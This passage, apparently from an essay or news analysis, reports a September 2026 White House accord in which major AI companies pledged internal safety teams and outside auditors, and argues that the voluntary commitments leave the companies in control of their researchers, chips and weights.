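On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court upheld the ban, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

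None of these commitments gives the government a role in building AI. The companies employ the safety teams, choose and pay the auditors, and keep their researchers, chips and weights. The government gets some assurance that somebody is checking, and a list of companies that have promised to cooperate, which could be useful later. This arrangement is closer to the friendly official visits that some people imagined in 2025 than to the merger of companies under government direction that Aschenbrenner described. A company that broke its commitments would be embarrassed and might lose government business, and Anthropic had already lost its Pentagon business for another reason.
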